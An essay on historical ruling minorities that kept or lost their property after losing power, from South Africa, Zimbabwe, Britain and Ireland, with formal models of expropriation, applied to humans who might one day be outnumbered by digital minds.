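# Declining groups that kept or lost their wealth after losing power, and what their history suggests for humans among digital minds

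## How a group can lose power and keep its property

Some ruling groups have kept their wealth for generations after losing control of the state, and others have lost it within a few years. Southern Africa has an example of each. White South Africans gave up their monopoly of government in 1994, at the country's first election open to adults of every race, but they stayed rich. *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Czajka and Gethin, 2025) estimates that in 2019 the average Black South African owned 6% as much as the average white South African. In Zimbabwe, about 2,500 white farmers owned 4,000 farms in 2000, half of the country's best farmland, according to *Zimbabwe still divided over land 25 years after white farmers evicted* (The Star, 2025). Robert Mugabe's government then launched a programme that took most of those farms, in some cases with deadly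 violence.

Both groups were settler minorities, meaning colonizers and their descendants who owned much of the land and capital in a country where other people far outnumbered them. The contrast between them is less clear than it looks, because in 1999 white Zimbabweans would also have seemed to be a group that had kept its wealth. They had lost political power at independence in 1980, but Musengi reports in *Zimbabwe's farmers push on as land grab compensation flounders* that they still owned most of the best farmland twenty years later.

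Historians and economists have studied many groups that lost power, including aristocrats after mass suffrage arrived, creditors in great inflations and landlords facing land reform. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the same history to learn what would happen to human property if humans became the group in decline.

### Power and property

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish two kinds of political power in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*. De jure power comes from law and institutions, and includes votes, seats and vetoes. De facto power comes from money, organization, force or control of something others need. A group can lose its de jure power in a day, when a new constitution takes effect. It usually loses de facto power more slowly, because giving more people the vote does not by itself take away the group's money or break up organizations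 such as a landowners' association.

Property is a claim to a thing or an income that other people will enforce, or at least respect. It depends on courts, land registries and police, so owners are at risk when they lose control of the state. But a deed from the old regime stays valid until someone changes the rule or stops enforcing it. To change the rule, a new majority has to organize, pass a law and find officials who will carry it out. Old owners who still have de facto power can obstruct each of these steps.

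Acemoglu and Robinson's example is the American South after the Civil War. Abolition ended the planters' ownership of other people, and freed slaves gained the vote, but the planters kept their land and local control. They blocked the distribution of land to freed families and, particularly after the last Northern troops left in 1877, used literacy tests and poll taxes to strip Black Southerners of the vote. They could do this because they still controlled the region's economic resources, had more education and found it easier to act together. The economy that emerged relied on low wages and repression, much like the old one, and lasted until Black migration to the North, mechanical cotton picking, the civil rights movement and federal intervention together broke it up.

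In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo argue that democracy often fails to redistribute wealth because the outgoing rulers write the rules. They report that Aristotle, Marx and the American founders all expected democracy to let the poor take from the rich, though these thinkers disagreed about whether democracy was a good thing. Albertus and Menaldo call a democracy "elite-biased" if it operates under a constitution written by the outgoing authoritarian regime. South Africa's settlement partly fit this pattern, since the old ruling party secured five years of shared government, and white civil servants, soldiers and police secured their jobs.

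Outgoing rulers often also ask for an entrenched guarantee, a promise written into a constitution or treaty so that an ordinary majority cannot repeal it. They ask because of a commitment problem: the party that is about to become stronger cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is. It is doubtful that a written text can solve that problem when the stronger party will also appoint the judges.

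### How wealth leaves a group

The most visible way a group loses its property is seizure, or expropriation, in which a state or a stronger group takes some or all of it without full payment. In a compensated transfer, the old owner sells under force or pressure but receives cash, bonds or shares. Land reform, the legal redistribution of farmland from large owners to tenants, labourers or the state, can be either, depending on the price.

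The real value of compensation can be hard to judge. In 2020 Zimbabwe agreed to pay its former farmers $3.5 billion for improvements to the farms, but nothing for the land itself. By October 2026 it had paid about $508 million, only $12.6 million of it in cash and the rest in bonds, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026). The Star describes the terms offered in 2025 as ten-year bonds paying 2% interest. An investor who wanted a 10% annual return would pay only about half the face value of such a bond, so a farmer who needed the money at once might get far less than the stated sum.

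Taxation reduces a group's wealth more slowly. A 40% tax on each inheritance leaves about a fifth of an estate after three deaths if the estate does not grow. But owners give assets away early, set up trusts or move their money abroad, so they often lose less than the tax rates imply. How much they lose depends a lot on the type of asset, because they can move shares abroad but not a farm.

Inflation erodes the value of claims fixed in money. If prices rise by 10% a year, a bond loses half its purchasing power in a little over seven years, while a farm or a factory may roughly keep its value. The borrower, often the state, gains what the lender loses. The typical loser is a rentier, someone who lives on income from property rather than work, whose income comes from bonds or fixed rents.

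A group can also lose its land through litigation and the forced sales that tend to follow. The new rulers recognize the old titles in principle but require the owners to prove them, perhaps in an unfamiliar language and under unfamiliar rules. An owner borrows to pay lawyers and taxes while the case drags on, and sells when the loan falls due. The owner may well win in court and still lose the land, even though each transaction was legal.

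Dilution is a fall in a group's share of total wealth because others grow richer. Unlike in the other cases, nobody takes anything from the group. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay on property and AI, uses the Industrial Revolution as its example. Industrialists started with much less wealth than landowners, but factories earned higher returns than land and could expand much further, so the industrialists soon overtook the landowners, even though the landowners kept their land.

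An entrenched legal guarantee against uncompensated taking addresses expropriation, and it may set a minimum price when a transfer is compensated. It does little about inflation or a ruinous lawsuit, and nothing about dilution.

### Three meanings of "kept its wealth"

A claim that a group kept its wealth can refer to how much the group owns, its share of all wealth, or its descendants' position in society. A group can keep one of these and lose the other two.

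In a hypothetical country of 100 households, ten old-owner households hold 80 of the 100 units of wealth, or 8 each, and the other ninety share the remaining 20. Two generations later there are still 100 households, but total wealth has grown to 1,000 units. The ten old-owner households now hold 12 units each, twenty newly rich households hold 30 each, and the remaining seventy hold 4 each. The old owners' descendants are 50% richer than their grandparents were, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 80% to 12%, and they have slipped from the richest tenth of households to the third-richest.

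If the state had instead seized all 80 units at the start, and the grandchildren had each built up 12 units from nothing as doctors and traders, the final figures would be the same. You can't tell from those figures alone whether a group kept its property or lost everything and recovered. The two cases have very different lessons for an owner who will have no way to earn a living afterwards.

Real data have the same ambiguities. Czajka and Gethin find that average white income in South Africa, before taxes and transfers, fell from 17 times average Black income in the mid-2000s to 9 times in 2019. That is a large relative decline, but average white income in 2019 was still close to Denmark's national average, and nearly half of the narrowing came from rapid income growth in the top tenth of the Black population. Wealth moves differently from income. Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin (2022), in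 *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993–2017*, found that the richest 10% owned 86% of all household wealth, with no sign of falling inequality since the end of apartheid. This shows how concentrated wealth is, but not whether the same people still hold it, since a country can stay just as unequal while the people at the top change.

The often-cited figure of 72% for white ownership of South African land covers only rural land registered to individuals, which made up 39% of private rural land in 2015 (Walker 2025, *Land ownership in South Africa*). Individual white owners therefore held about 28% of private rural land. Trusts, companies and community organizations held most of the rest, and the government's audit did not try to classify these owners by race. Many of their shareholders and beneficiaries were presumably white, so 28% understates white ownership.

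The right measure of wealth depends on what the wealth is for. The absolute amount largely determines how well a family can eat and house itself. The group's share of total wealth matters more when it has to bid against others for something scarce, like land in a good location or the attention of politicians.

### Humans as the group in decline

Digital minds are AI systems or emulated brains (computer simulations of particular brains) that have their own interests and could be copied quickly in great numbers. A digital majority would be a population of digital minds that outnumbers humans and holds most political and economic power.

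The scenario differs from ordinary population change because digital minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a new digital mind requires only hardware, and that people can keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in centuries. A population of one million that doubled every year would pass eight billion in thirteen years.

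Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds formed an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. Humans would then hold their houses, shares and pensions on terms set by others, much as white South Africans have since 1994. This is a claim about what democratic principles imply, and several things would have to happen before it applied to any actual state.

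Digital minds would first have to exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, defining a digital mind more strictly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible, a 20% chance that one will have been created by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important.

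There would also have to be very many of them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. But Shiller uses a looser definition, based on observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and doesn't claim that the systems feel anything. The estimate also counts systems by the roles they fill, so one model on one cluster of chips might count a hundred times if it served as a hundred people's virtual friends. A constitution may well not give that model a hundred votes, or even one.

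Giving digital minds the vote is the most uncertain step. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade of the first one's creation, but only limited support for full civil rights. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, allow that some digital minds might have a claim to political status, but caution that current human norms will not always fit beings so different from us.

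Humans might lose de facto power before de jure power, which would be an unusual order. The Southern planters and the white South Africans lost de jure power first and then relied on their money, education and organization. Humans could keep their votes and title deeds for some time while digital minds took over the work, the expertise and the running of institutions. Human owners would then have legal rights but little else to protect their property, so the survival of groups with the opposite advantages is weak evidence about how they would fare.

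Absolute wealth and share of wealth could also diverge to an extreme here. Shulman and Bostrom consider a division in which humans receive 0.01% of all resources and digital minds receive the rest. They suggest that ordinary people might find this at least 90% as desirable as receiving everything, because digital minds could make the total so vast. Total wealth would have to grow ten-thousandfold before a 0.01% share equalled everything people own today. Humans would then have kept their absolute wealth while losing almost all of their share.

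### Choosing the cases

Lessons from history depend on which groups are in the sample. A sound sample includes any group that owned a large part of a society's wealth and then lost political power or became heavily outnumbered, whatever happened to it next. Such a sample is hard to assemble because people recall cases by how they ended.

Expropriations leave more of a historical record than cases where a group keeps its property, because they produce refugees, lawsuits, memoirs and anniversary coverage in newspapers. For example, if 20 of 100 declining groups were expropriated, historians might write about 15 of those but only 8 of the 80 that kept their property. A reader of the 23 histories would conclude that about two-thirds of declining groups lose their property, when the true figure is one in five.

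There is also a bias in the other direction, because groups that their successors killed, scattered or absorbed leave few records, and often no descendants who identify with them and research their history. Estate papers, genealogies and tax rolls come disproportionately from places where both owners and archives survived. Nobody knows how far the two biases offset each other, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

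Whether a group appears to have kept its wealth also depends on when we look. For two decades after losing power, white Zimbabweans seemed to have kept their property, but then they were expropriated. Any group that still holds its property today could yet lose it the same way.

Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing which cases to study before they look at the results, for example by including every country that democratized after a certain year, or every wealthy household in an old census. Even then, they will miss groups that left no records, such as a people that conquerors wiped out before anyone took a census.

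## Why a new majority might leave old owners alone: the formal models

The surviving cases are too uneven a sample to show, on their own, why some majorities took the old owners' property and others did not. Economists and political scientists have also studied the question with formal models. These describe simplified situations in which a few groups, with stated aims and powers, each do the best they can given what the others do. A model may be wrong, but its builder has to state the assumptions its predictions depend on.

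The models start from the puzzle of why one group would seize another's property when both could gain from a deal. Seizure usually destroys some of the property's value, through fighting, neglect or the flight of people who know how to run it, and the two sides could avoid that waste and share what they saved. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that if rights were secure and bargaining cost nothing, resources would end up with whoever valued them most, regardless of who owned them at first. Alston and Mueller (2022), in *Property Rights in Historical Political Economy*, review why politics doesn't work like this, and one of the main reasons is the commitment problem.

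### The commitment problem

In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 model of democratization, a rich elite governs a poor majority that is only sometimes strong enough to revolt. According to Fearon's summary in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, revolutions happen because the rich cannot commit to keep sharing their wealth once the poor are weak again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a revolution would bring the poor 6 a year forever, and that they are strong enough to revolt in one year out of ten. In such a year the elite offers to hand over 10 every year from then on. The poor would much prefer this to a revolution, but they can see that the elite will stop paying when the danger has passed. They can count only on 10 now and 10 in each later year when they are strong again, and those later payments average 1 a year. If they value a payment next year at 95% of the same payment today, the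 offer is worth 29 to them and revolution is worth 120. They revolt, although both sides would have been better off if the poor could have relied on a smaller annual payment, such as 7.

The elite can avoid a revolt by giving the poor the vote. Voters can set taxes every year, including the years when they could not have revolted. If they collect 7 a year, democracy is worth 140 to them, and they have no reason to revolt. The elite loses 7 a year but keeps the rest of its wealth. But an elite that faced a threat in nine years out of ten might never have to give up power, because its promise would be worth 181. In this model, elites extend the vote when the threat is serious but temporary.

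In a democracy, the majority is now the side that cannot credibly promise to keep taxes on the rich moderate, so the rich may back a coup in a year when they are strong enough. The model predicts coups mainly where voters redistribute a lot, which tends to be where inequality is high.

The model assumes that rich and poor each act as a single group and care only about income. It would count against the model if elites often extended the vote without any threat of unrest, or if they submitted to heavy taxes when they could easily have overthrown the government. Many governments gave women the vote with no prospect of a women's revolution, which fits the model poorly.

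### Fighting early and bargaining early

Fearon's 1998 model of ethnic war applies the same logic to a minority that finds itself in a new state run by another group. At independence the state has a weak army and police force. The minority can fight for its own state at once, or wait and see how the new government treats it. If it waits, the government builds up its forces, and a later rebellion is less likely to succeed.

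Suppose the minority's land and businesses are worth 100. At independence, the minority has a 60% chance of winning a war and keeping everything, and a war would cost each side 20, so fighting is worth 40 to the minority. A few years later, its chance of winning is only 20%, so fighting is worth nothing and the government could take almost everything without provoking a revolt. The minority therefore fights at independence, because waiting would leave it with close to zero.

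The majority has a 40% chance of winning 100, so after subtracting the cost of the war it expects only 20. Both sides would therefore gain from a deal that left the minority with 60. The majority would gladly promise this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it had an army.

The fall in the minority's strength causes the war here. If its chance of winning stayed at 60%, the government would always have to leave it at least 40, and a bargain could hold. If its chance had been 20% from the start, it would have gained nothing by fighting and would have submitted or left.

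Fearon's example was the Serbs of Krajina, a region of Croatia. According to a chapter on Bosnia in *Understanding Civil War*, nationalists under Franjo Tudjman won Croatia's election in April 1990, and by August the Krajina Serbs were campaigning for autonomy. They argued that if Croatia could secede from Yugoslavia, they could secede from Croatia. War broke out in 1991. Fighting early may have been a reasonable gamble for the Serbs, but in 1995 the Croatian army retook the region, and most of them fled, leaving their homes behind.

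A declining group can instead bargain early, if it gets something that will keep its value after the group becomes weak. In the example, a cash payment of 60 that the minority could take abroad would prevent the war, but a promise to pay 60 over the next twenty years would not. For the same reason, government bonds are poor compensation for expropriated owners, who must keep trusting the government that took their property. Command posts in the army or control of a region might also keep their value. A group has the most to trade while it still governs, so it may do better to negotiate before it has to, as white South Africa's leaders did.

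Some statistical evidence supports the idea that stronger groups get a better deal. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, a study of ethnic groups around the world, suggests that governments share power strategically, depending on how dangerous a challenger is and whether the government can offer it credible guarantees.

It is less clear how many wars the model explains. Fearon himself writes that in many wars, perhaps most, leaders on both sides seem to want to fight for a while to see whether they can win. Fearon and Laitin found that ethnic diversity alone does not make a country more prone to civil war, and that strong grievances poorly predict where wars break out. A minority that stayed peaceful without any guarantee, even though its strength was plainly about to fall, would be evidence against Fearon's model. The Russians of Estonia and Latvia, who lost their privileged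 position in 1991 and did not rebel, look like such a minority. A defender of the model could reply that war would have harmed them too much, or that they expected to live better there than in Russia. That may well be true, but one could explain almost any peaceful outcome this way afterwards.

### When seizure pays

Most old owners cannot fight a war. They may still be safe if the majority would lose by taking their property, and a simple calculation shows when it would.

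Suppose a farm yields 5 a year, and the majority taxes its owner at 30%. The majority's discount factor is 0.95, so it values 1 next year as much as 0.95 today. An endless yearly income that starts now is then worth the yearly amount divided by 0.05. If the majority leaves the farm alone, it collects 1.5 a year, which is worth 30. If it seizes the farm and runs it equally well, it gets the full 5 a year, which is worth 100. The difference of 70 is equivalent to 3.5 a year, so the majority gains from seizure unless it loses at least that much a year elsewhere as a result.

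A skilled owner could be safer. If the farm would yield only 1 a year under new owners, seizing it is worth 20, so the majority does better to leave it alone and collect the tax. But the owner's skill has to be exceptional. A farmer who gets twice as much from the land as anyone else could is still not safe, because new owners would produce 2.5 a year and the tax brings in only 1.5. At a 30% tax rate, the owner is safe only if new owners would produce at least 70% less. A higher tax rate makes the owner safer. At 60%, the farmer who is twice as good would keep the farm.

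Skill also protects the farmer's ownership of the farm better than it protects his income. If he would keep working for 0.5 a year, the majority could raise the tax to 90% and collect 4.5 a year without seizing anything. Skill does not protect an owner whom the majority could outperform. If the new owners would get 10 a year from the farm, seizing it is worth 200. Human owners among digital minds might easily be in that position.

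The other protection is that a seizure discourages the remaining owners from investing. Suppose there are twenty such farms and the majority seizes one. The other nineteen yield a total of 95 a year and pay 28.5 in tax. If their owners become afraid and invest less, so that output falls by about an eighth, the majority loses about 3.5 a year in tax, which is enough to make the seizure a mistake. This protection works even if the farmer who lost the land had no skill.

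However, this protects a single owner much better than a whole class. If the majority seizes all twenty farms at once, there are no other farmers left to frighten. The damage then has to come from people outside the group, such as foreign lenders or owners of a different kind of property, and they will stop lending or investing only if they think they could be next.

The damage may also be delayed, because frightened owners may keep using their existing barns and machines and simply not replace them. If the damage begins only after ten years, it has to reach about 5.8 a year to deter a majority with a discount factor of 0.95. For a government that is fighting for survival and has a discount factor of 0.8, the figure is about 33. That is more than all the tax the other nineteen farms pay, so even losing all of it would not deter such a government.

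### Owners who were hard to replace

Rajan and Zingales (2003), in *The Emergence of Strong Property Rights*, use the owner's skill to explain how property became secure in England. Their argument is historical and has no equations. It assumes that the government cares about the revenue and power that property can produce, and that some owners are much better than others at producing them.

The great lords of the Middle Ages were easy to replace. Their estates were too big for one person to know well, so they employed overseers and followed custom, and another lord could have done the same. A king who took an estate from one lord and gave it to another would collect about as much as before. Lords were protected by their private armies, which Henry VII began breaking up after 1485. He also confiscated the land of lords who might threaten the throne. Henry VIII then dissolved the monasteries,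 which by some estimates held over 30% of England's land.

Much of this land came onto the market, and prosperous farmers, lawyers and merchants bought it. These new owners, the gentry, ran smaller estates and knew them closely. They decided what to plant, experimented with crop rotation and irrigation, and were better at picking tenants. Rajan and Zingales argue that a far-sighted king would rather tax them steadily than expropriate them, since their land would have been worth much less without them. The gentry also collected the king's taxes, ran the local courts, and could coordinate through Parliament. In a war, soldiers would follow whoever could pay them, and the gentry could promise more.

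The better-known explanation for England's secure property is constitutional. As recently as 1672, Charles II had suspended payments to the Crown's bankers. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown accepted Parliament's supremacy in making law, and lenders began to trust the government. Its debt grew seventeenfold by 1697, while the interest rate fell from 14% soon after the revolution to about 6%. Rajan and Zingales accept that the constitution made the change harder to reverse, but they point out that Parliament had already overthrown two kings when it won these concessions. On their account, the settlement of 1688 confirmed a shift of power that had already happened. If so, how well an entrenched guarantee protects people depends on how much power they have.

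But skill probably mattered less than they suggest. A king who seized one squire's land could have sold it to another competent squire, wasting little unless the first squire's knowledge was specific to those fields. The farm example also suggests that a lightly taxed owner needs an enormous advantage in skill to be safe. The gentry's hold on tax collection, the courts and Parliament was probably at least as important, and they could have kept that de facto power even if they had been mediocre farmers.

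A group's skills also don't protect its wealth if others can seize and spend it without those skills. The Knights Templar, a military order, ran the most sophisticated bank in medieval Europe, with branches from Paris to Jerusalem. In 1307 Philip IV of France, who badly needed money, arrested their leaders on charges of heresy and took over their treasury.

Zimbabwe's government took land from productive owners after 2000 and accepted a collapse in output, which is evidence against the theory. Rajan and Zingales allow for such cases, because they say skill protects owners only to the extent that the government respects economic value. A government that needs land to reward its supporters may not care much about next year's harvest. But this condition makes the theory hard to apply in advance, since we'd have to know what the government wanted.

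The type of property also matters. *Property Rights Security in a Self-Sustaining Equilibrium of Institutions* (Huang 2021) models a ruler who promises a moderate tax but may later override the law and take more. The ruler can take a larger share of land than of capital, because capital is easier to move or hide. As capital grows, its owners become rich enough to make the ruler share power, and the courts then improve. In the model, the law protects people only while they could defend themselves collectively. The model also implies that ordinary people's property is unlikely to be secure in a country that lives off natural resources. Botswana, which built its economy on diamonds and has a good record on property rights, is arguably a counterexample.

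In Caselli's model of ethnic conflict, a winning coalition has to keep others from joining it to share the spoils. A visible marker such as ethnicity makes this easier, and so makes seizure more tempting. A landowner of the same ethnicity as the new rulers may be able to join the ruling party and blend in. White farmers in Zimbabwe could hardly do so, and a human would presumably find it even harder to pass as a digital mind.

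### Buying back lost power

In these models the owners mostly wait for the majority to decide, but they could also spend money on politics. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a small elite and a much larger population of workers. If the labour market is competitive, workers earn everything they produce and the elite earns nothing. If the elite can repress labour, for example by making it hard for workers to leave a plantation, wages fall and the elite takes most of the difference, although some output is lost.

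Suppose this model has 10 landowners and 1,000 workers, and each worker produces 1. If repression wastes a tenth of all output and leaves the workers with 60% of the rest, each worker's income falls from 1 to 0.54, a loss of 0.46, while each landowner gains 36. A landowner therefore has almost eighty times as much at stake as a worker, and only nine other people to organize with. Most workers will be tempted to leave the struggle to others.

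The two sides compete for power every year. The elite's power depends on how much it spends on politics and how effective the spending is. The workers can spend money too, and their power gets a random boost because a large crowd organizes better in some years than in others. Democracy adds a fixed amount to the workers' power. The stronger side chooses this year's labour system and next year's political regime.

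Now suppose the country becomes a democracy and the workers' bonus is worth 5 points of power. If each unit of spending buys the elite one point, the elite can restore the old odds by spending 5 more units. In the basic model it does so, provided that its money is as effective as before and the prize is still worth the cost. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result "invariance". The elite is just as likely to get its preferred labour system as under the old regime, but it has to spend more on bribery, captured parties or paramilitaries.

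A somewhat larger democratic bonus can strengthen the elite's hold on power, because the elite then has more to lose under democracy and spends more to end it. If the bonus is large enough, however, the elite stops trying and democracy becomes permanent. When the political system is harder to change than the economic one, a country can remain democratic while its economic rules keep favouring the elite, a pattern Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

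The model is about wages, but an elite could use the same methods to block land reform or a wealth tax. It predicts that elites will spend more on politics after they lose de jure power, and that they will give up more easily when they have less to gain, for instance when their workers can find jobs elsewhere. The model would be wrong if rich, well-organized elites usually spent less after democratization. Elites do not always fully offset the effect of democratization on policy, since Acemoglu and Robinson themselves note that it brought important policy changes in nineteenth-century Britain. They allow for a partial offset, which fits Britain but also makes the model harder to refute.

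The assumption that large groups organize badly might not hold for digital minds. Ten landowners can easily beat a million workers who distrust each other and leave the organizing to someone else. But a million copies of one mind, with the same aims, might not have these problems.

### The hostage game

A constitution can also give the old owners a way to hurt the majority if it treats them badly. Inman and Rubinfeld (2012), in *Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition*, argue that South Africa's federal system did this. The Black majority controls the national government, which sets taxes on the white elite. Provinces run schools and health care, which poor people need most, and a party with white support could expect to win at least one province, the Western Cape. Inman and Rubinfeld call this a "hostage game" because each side controls something the other cares about.

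Suppose a tax increase would bring the majority another 6 a year, but from the following year the province would respond by cutting services worth 9 a year to the majority's supporters. The majority would gain 6 in the first year and lose 3 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later losses are worth 57, so the majority leaves taxes alone. It would raise them if its discount factor were below two-thirds. The province's threat deters the majority as the 3.5 a year of damage does in the farm example, but here the constitution's drafters created the deterrent deliberately.

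For this bargain to work, the minority has to keep winning the province and be willing to carry out its threat. The national government must also be unable to abolish the province or deliver the services itself. Inman and Rubinfeld fitted their model to the South African economy at the time of the transition and found that the bargain could hold under plausible assumptions about how patient the new majority was and how much it wanted to redistribute. They were less confident about its future under Jacob Zuma, who became president in 2009.

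The Western Cape may not have been a big enough hostage. It had only about a tenth of the country's people in the 1990s, while the national government could tax rich people everywhere. The model also implies that taxes on the elite should rise if the majority captures the province. Between 2004 and 2009, all nine provinces had premiers from the African National Congress, the national ruling party, yet the top rate of income tax stayed at 40%. The party may have held back because it expected to lose the Western Cape again, as it did in 2009, but some other restraint seems more likely, such as the fear of driving away investors and skilled workers.

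### What models can and cannot show

The models show that a majority can have selfish reasons to leave old owners alone and what those reasons depend on, but not how large any of these factors are. In the farm example, whether a seizure benefits the new owners depends on how badly they would farm, which can't be derived from a theorem. The models also don't usually explain how a group comes to act as one. A real majority includes ministers who want land for themselves, voters who want revenge and officials who would rather not be involved. A seizure that hurts the majority as a whole may still benefit the people who order it.

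Powell (2006), writing about wars between states, warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label that explains very little if researchers find a different commitment problem in every case. Powell therefore looks for a few mechanisms that recur in many cases. The same difficulty arises with South Africa, where white owners kept most of their property after 1994. We would expect this if their skills were hard to replace, if seizure would have scared off investors, if they bought political influence, or if the Western Cape was a useful hostage. We can't tell from one country which of these mattered most.

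The models also treat as fixed some things that digital minds could change. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model, the membership of each group never changes, and Huang assumes a constant population. A bargain that suits both sides at their current sizes might not last if one side doubled every year and kept getting better at running what the other side owned. Fearon's model suggests that such a rapid shift in power would make promises especially hard to believe.

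## Case histories: aristocracies under mass suffrage

In the nineteenth century, a few thousand families in countries such as Britain and Sweden owned much of the land, and over the next few decades they lost political power to voters who owned very little. Acemoglu and Robinson's models describe roughly this situation, but outcomes varied widely. British landowners were free to keep or sell their estates but faced rising taxes. Irish landlords sold their land to their tenants for cash advanced by the British government. Sweden's great noble families still own much of its farmland. Germany's estate owners kept their land through the revolution of 1918, but many lost it under Soviet occupation in 1945. India's princes gave up their states in exchange for pensions that lasted until 1971.

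### Britain

In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to The New York Review of Books. Landowners also dominated most cabinets and the House of Lords, which could veto any bill. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave most men the vote, and a 1918 law extended it to nearly all men and to most women over 30.

Cheap grain hurt landowners before voters did. Railways and steamships brought American wheat to Europe, farm prices fell, and the average rent per acre dropped by 29% between 1877 and 1901. Debt made the loss worse. If an estate collected £10,000 a year in rent and owed £5,000 in mortgage interest and allowances to relatives, a 29% fall in rent would cut the owner's remaining income by 58%, from £5,000 to £2,100.

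The Finance Act of 1894 charged a duty of up to 8% on what a person left at death, including land. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher death duties and new taxes on land values, and the Lords rejected the budget. The government fought two elections over the issue in 1910, and the king agreed to appoint enough new lords to outvote the old ones if necessary. The Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act 1911, which ended their veto over money bills and let them delay most other bills for only about two years. Their veto was centuries old, but no entrenched rule protected it from a Commons majority that had the king's support.

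The best-known account of the landowners' decline is the historian David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). According to the *London Review of Books* review of the book, landed families suffered an unprecedented financial collapse between 1875 and 1925, and the less wealthy suffered most. The review attributes the collapse to imported food and crippling taxes, and adds that threats of redistribution led many great owners to sell before it was too late. But the tax rates it cites, 97.5% on income and 65% on estates at death, date from the Second World War, so they can't explain sales a generation earlier, when the top death duty was 40% or less.

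Historians also disagree about how much land the owners sold. In 1921 the *Estates Gazette*, a property journal, announced that about a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands* (2016) puts the area at six to eight million acres, which would make it the largest transfer of land since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries. The historian F. M. L. Thompson made the one-quarter figure famous in the 1960s. John Beckett and Michael Turner re-examined it in 2007 and concluded that owners had sold much less. Thompson then defended the higher estimate.

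Figures on how much land farmers owned offer a rough check on the claim that a quarter of the country changed hands. *The Tenure of Agricultural Land* (1925) quotes a statement from December 1924 that the number of farmers who owned their land had doubled in five years, and that they held about 25% of farmed land. If their share of the land had also doubled, about an eighth of farmland had passed from landlords to farmers. A quarter of the country could still have changed hands if landlords also sold to each other or buyers quickly resold, but landlords as a class would have lost much less than a quarter.

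An owner could also sell land without losing wealth. Land that rented for £1,000 a year would fetch £25,000 if it sold at 25 times the rent. In government stock paying 5%, that sum would bring in £1,250 a year, with no repairs and no tenants in arrears. Thompson later called the sales a "self-liquidation" that turned landowners into moving targets for reformers. An owner who fears the majority can exchange property it resents for property it hardly notices, if someone will still pay a good price. The models in the previous section mostly leave out this option.

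Wealth records from these years are harder to interpret. The historian W. D. Rubinstein pointed out that the number of very valuable estates passing to heirs each year rose by half between 1910 and 1929. This is weaker evidence against a collapse than it seems. Retail prices rose by more than 60% over the same period, so some families would have crossed any fixed threshold without becoming richer.

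Most of the largest estates survived, though smaller. All the dukes' estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four of 26 disappeared. In 1980 about half of the large landowning families still held all or much of the core estate they had owned a century before. Landowners had formed a lobby, the Country Landowners' Association, in 1907, and from 1925 death duties were lower on farmland than on other property. Planning for death duties also helped, although it could fail. According to The Spectator (1990), the tenth Duke of Devonshire died about four months too early to spare his heirs the full duty. The family gave up one of its great houses, Hardwick Hall, and a lot of land and art, but kept Chatsworth.

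### Ireland

Irish landlords lived under the same Parliament and suffered the same fall in farm prices, but their tenants were much better organized than English ones. In 1879 tenants formed the Land League, which led rent strikes and shunned anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. An act of 1881 then let special courts fix rents for 15 years at a time. The courts cut rents by about a fifth in the first round and about another fifth in the second. A landlord could therefore lose over a third of his income without compensation and still hold the title to his land.

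These landlords' tenants already ran the farms, so output would hardly have fallen if the landlords had vanished. The farm example in the previous section suggests that an Irish majority in full control would have had little reason to pay them. But the decision belonged to Parliament in London, where landowners still had many friends and governments of both parties wanted to end the unrest.

In 1885 Parliament began lending Irish tenants the full price of their farms, with an initial fund of £5 million. The Wyndham Act of 1903 made the terms good enough for sales on a huge scale. The tenant borrowed the whole price from the state and repaid it at 3.25% a year for 68½ years. The landlord received cash, plus a 12% bonus from the Treasury.

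For example, a tenant whose rent was £50 a year might agree to pay £37.50 instead. At 3.25%, that sum would repay a loan of about £1,154, which would go to the landlord. The bonus would bring the landlord's total to about £1,292. Invested at 3.5%, this would earn £45 a year, almost as much as the old rent and with much less trouble. The tenant would pay a quarter less than the old rent and eventually own the farm. Both could gain because the government borrowed at low interest and taxpayers funded the bonus.

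By 1914, according to The Spectator, the policy had affected the owners of around 11 million acres, more than half of Ireland. Landlords who sold later did worse. An act of 1909 replaced cash with government stock, which soon traded below its face value. A 1923 act of the newly independent Irish Free State forced most of the remaining landlords to sell, generally at lower prices and for bonds. Between 1920 and 1923 arsonists also burned some 275 country houses there.

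The landlords who had taken cash no longer depended on anyone's promise. In 1932 a new Irish government under Éamon de Valera stopped sending the farmers' repayments, about £3 million a year, to London. Britain retaliated with tariffs, and in 1938 it accepted a single payment of £10 million to settle the dispute. The default cost British taxpayers a lot of money but cost the former landlords nothing. They had avoided the commitment problem because a rich outside government paid them at once and took over the risk. Some still ended up with little, since much of the price went to pay off their mortgages.

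### Sweden

By the mid-1600s, Sweden's nobles owned about two-thirds of the farmland in Sweden and Finland, but King Karl XI later took back much of it for the Crown. The nobles' political position recovered, and in the nineteenth century they and their allies designed a parliament that would slow their loss of power.

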